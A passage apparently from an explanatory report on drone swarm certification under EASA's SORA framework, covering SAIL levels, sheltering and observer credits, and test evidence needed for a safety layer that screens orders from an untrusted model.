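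The company would also have to repeat its radio survey among the houses and keep every drone within sight of an observer. It could do all this, but an authority should ask for the layer's test results even though objective 5 requires only low-robustness design evidence.

### Why the city case stops at EASA

Over the city, the sheltering credit brings the operation to SAIL IV. At that level, all 17 objectives require proof, and the company's portfolio must include a design verification report from EASA, however good its crew and procedures are.

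The hardest part of obtaining the report would be showing that the system can detect a wrong but valid choice of relay. The designer could ask EASA to verify the safety layer and treat the model as an untrusted source of suggestions. If half of the permitted losses are again set aside for bad orders, the layer could miss at most one dangerous order in 150,000. To show that it meets this limit, the designer would need 450,000 test orders without a miss. Simulation could produce that many, but EASA would have to accept that they represent flights over a city.

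The company could try to avoid SAIL IV by claiming more credits. If it claimed credit for sheltering, used drones under 900 grams and posted observers, the city operation would be at SAIL III, and SORA would not require EASA to examine the design. The observers would need a clear view of every drone and the sky around it, which is difficult among tall buildings. If they lost that view, the air risk class would return to c and the operation to SAIL IV.

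Even if EASA issued the report, the national authority would still have to decide whether this company, with its crew and procedures, may fly the swarm over the city.
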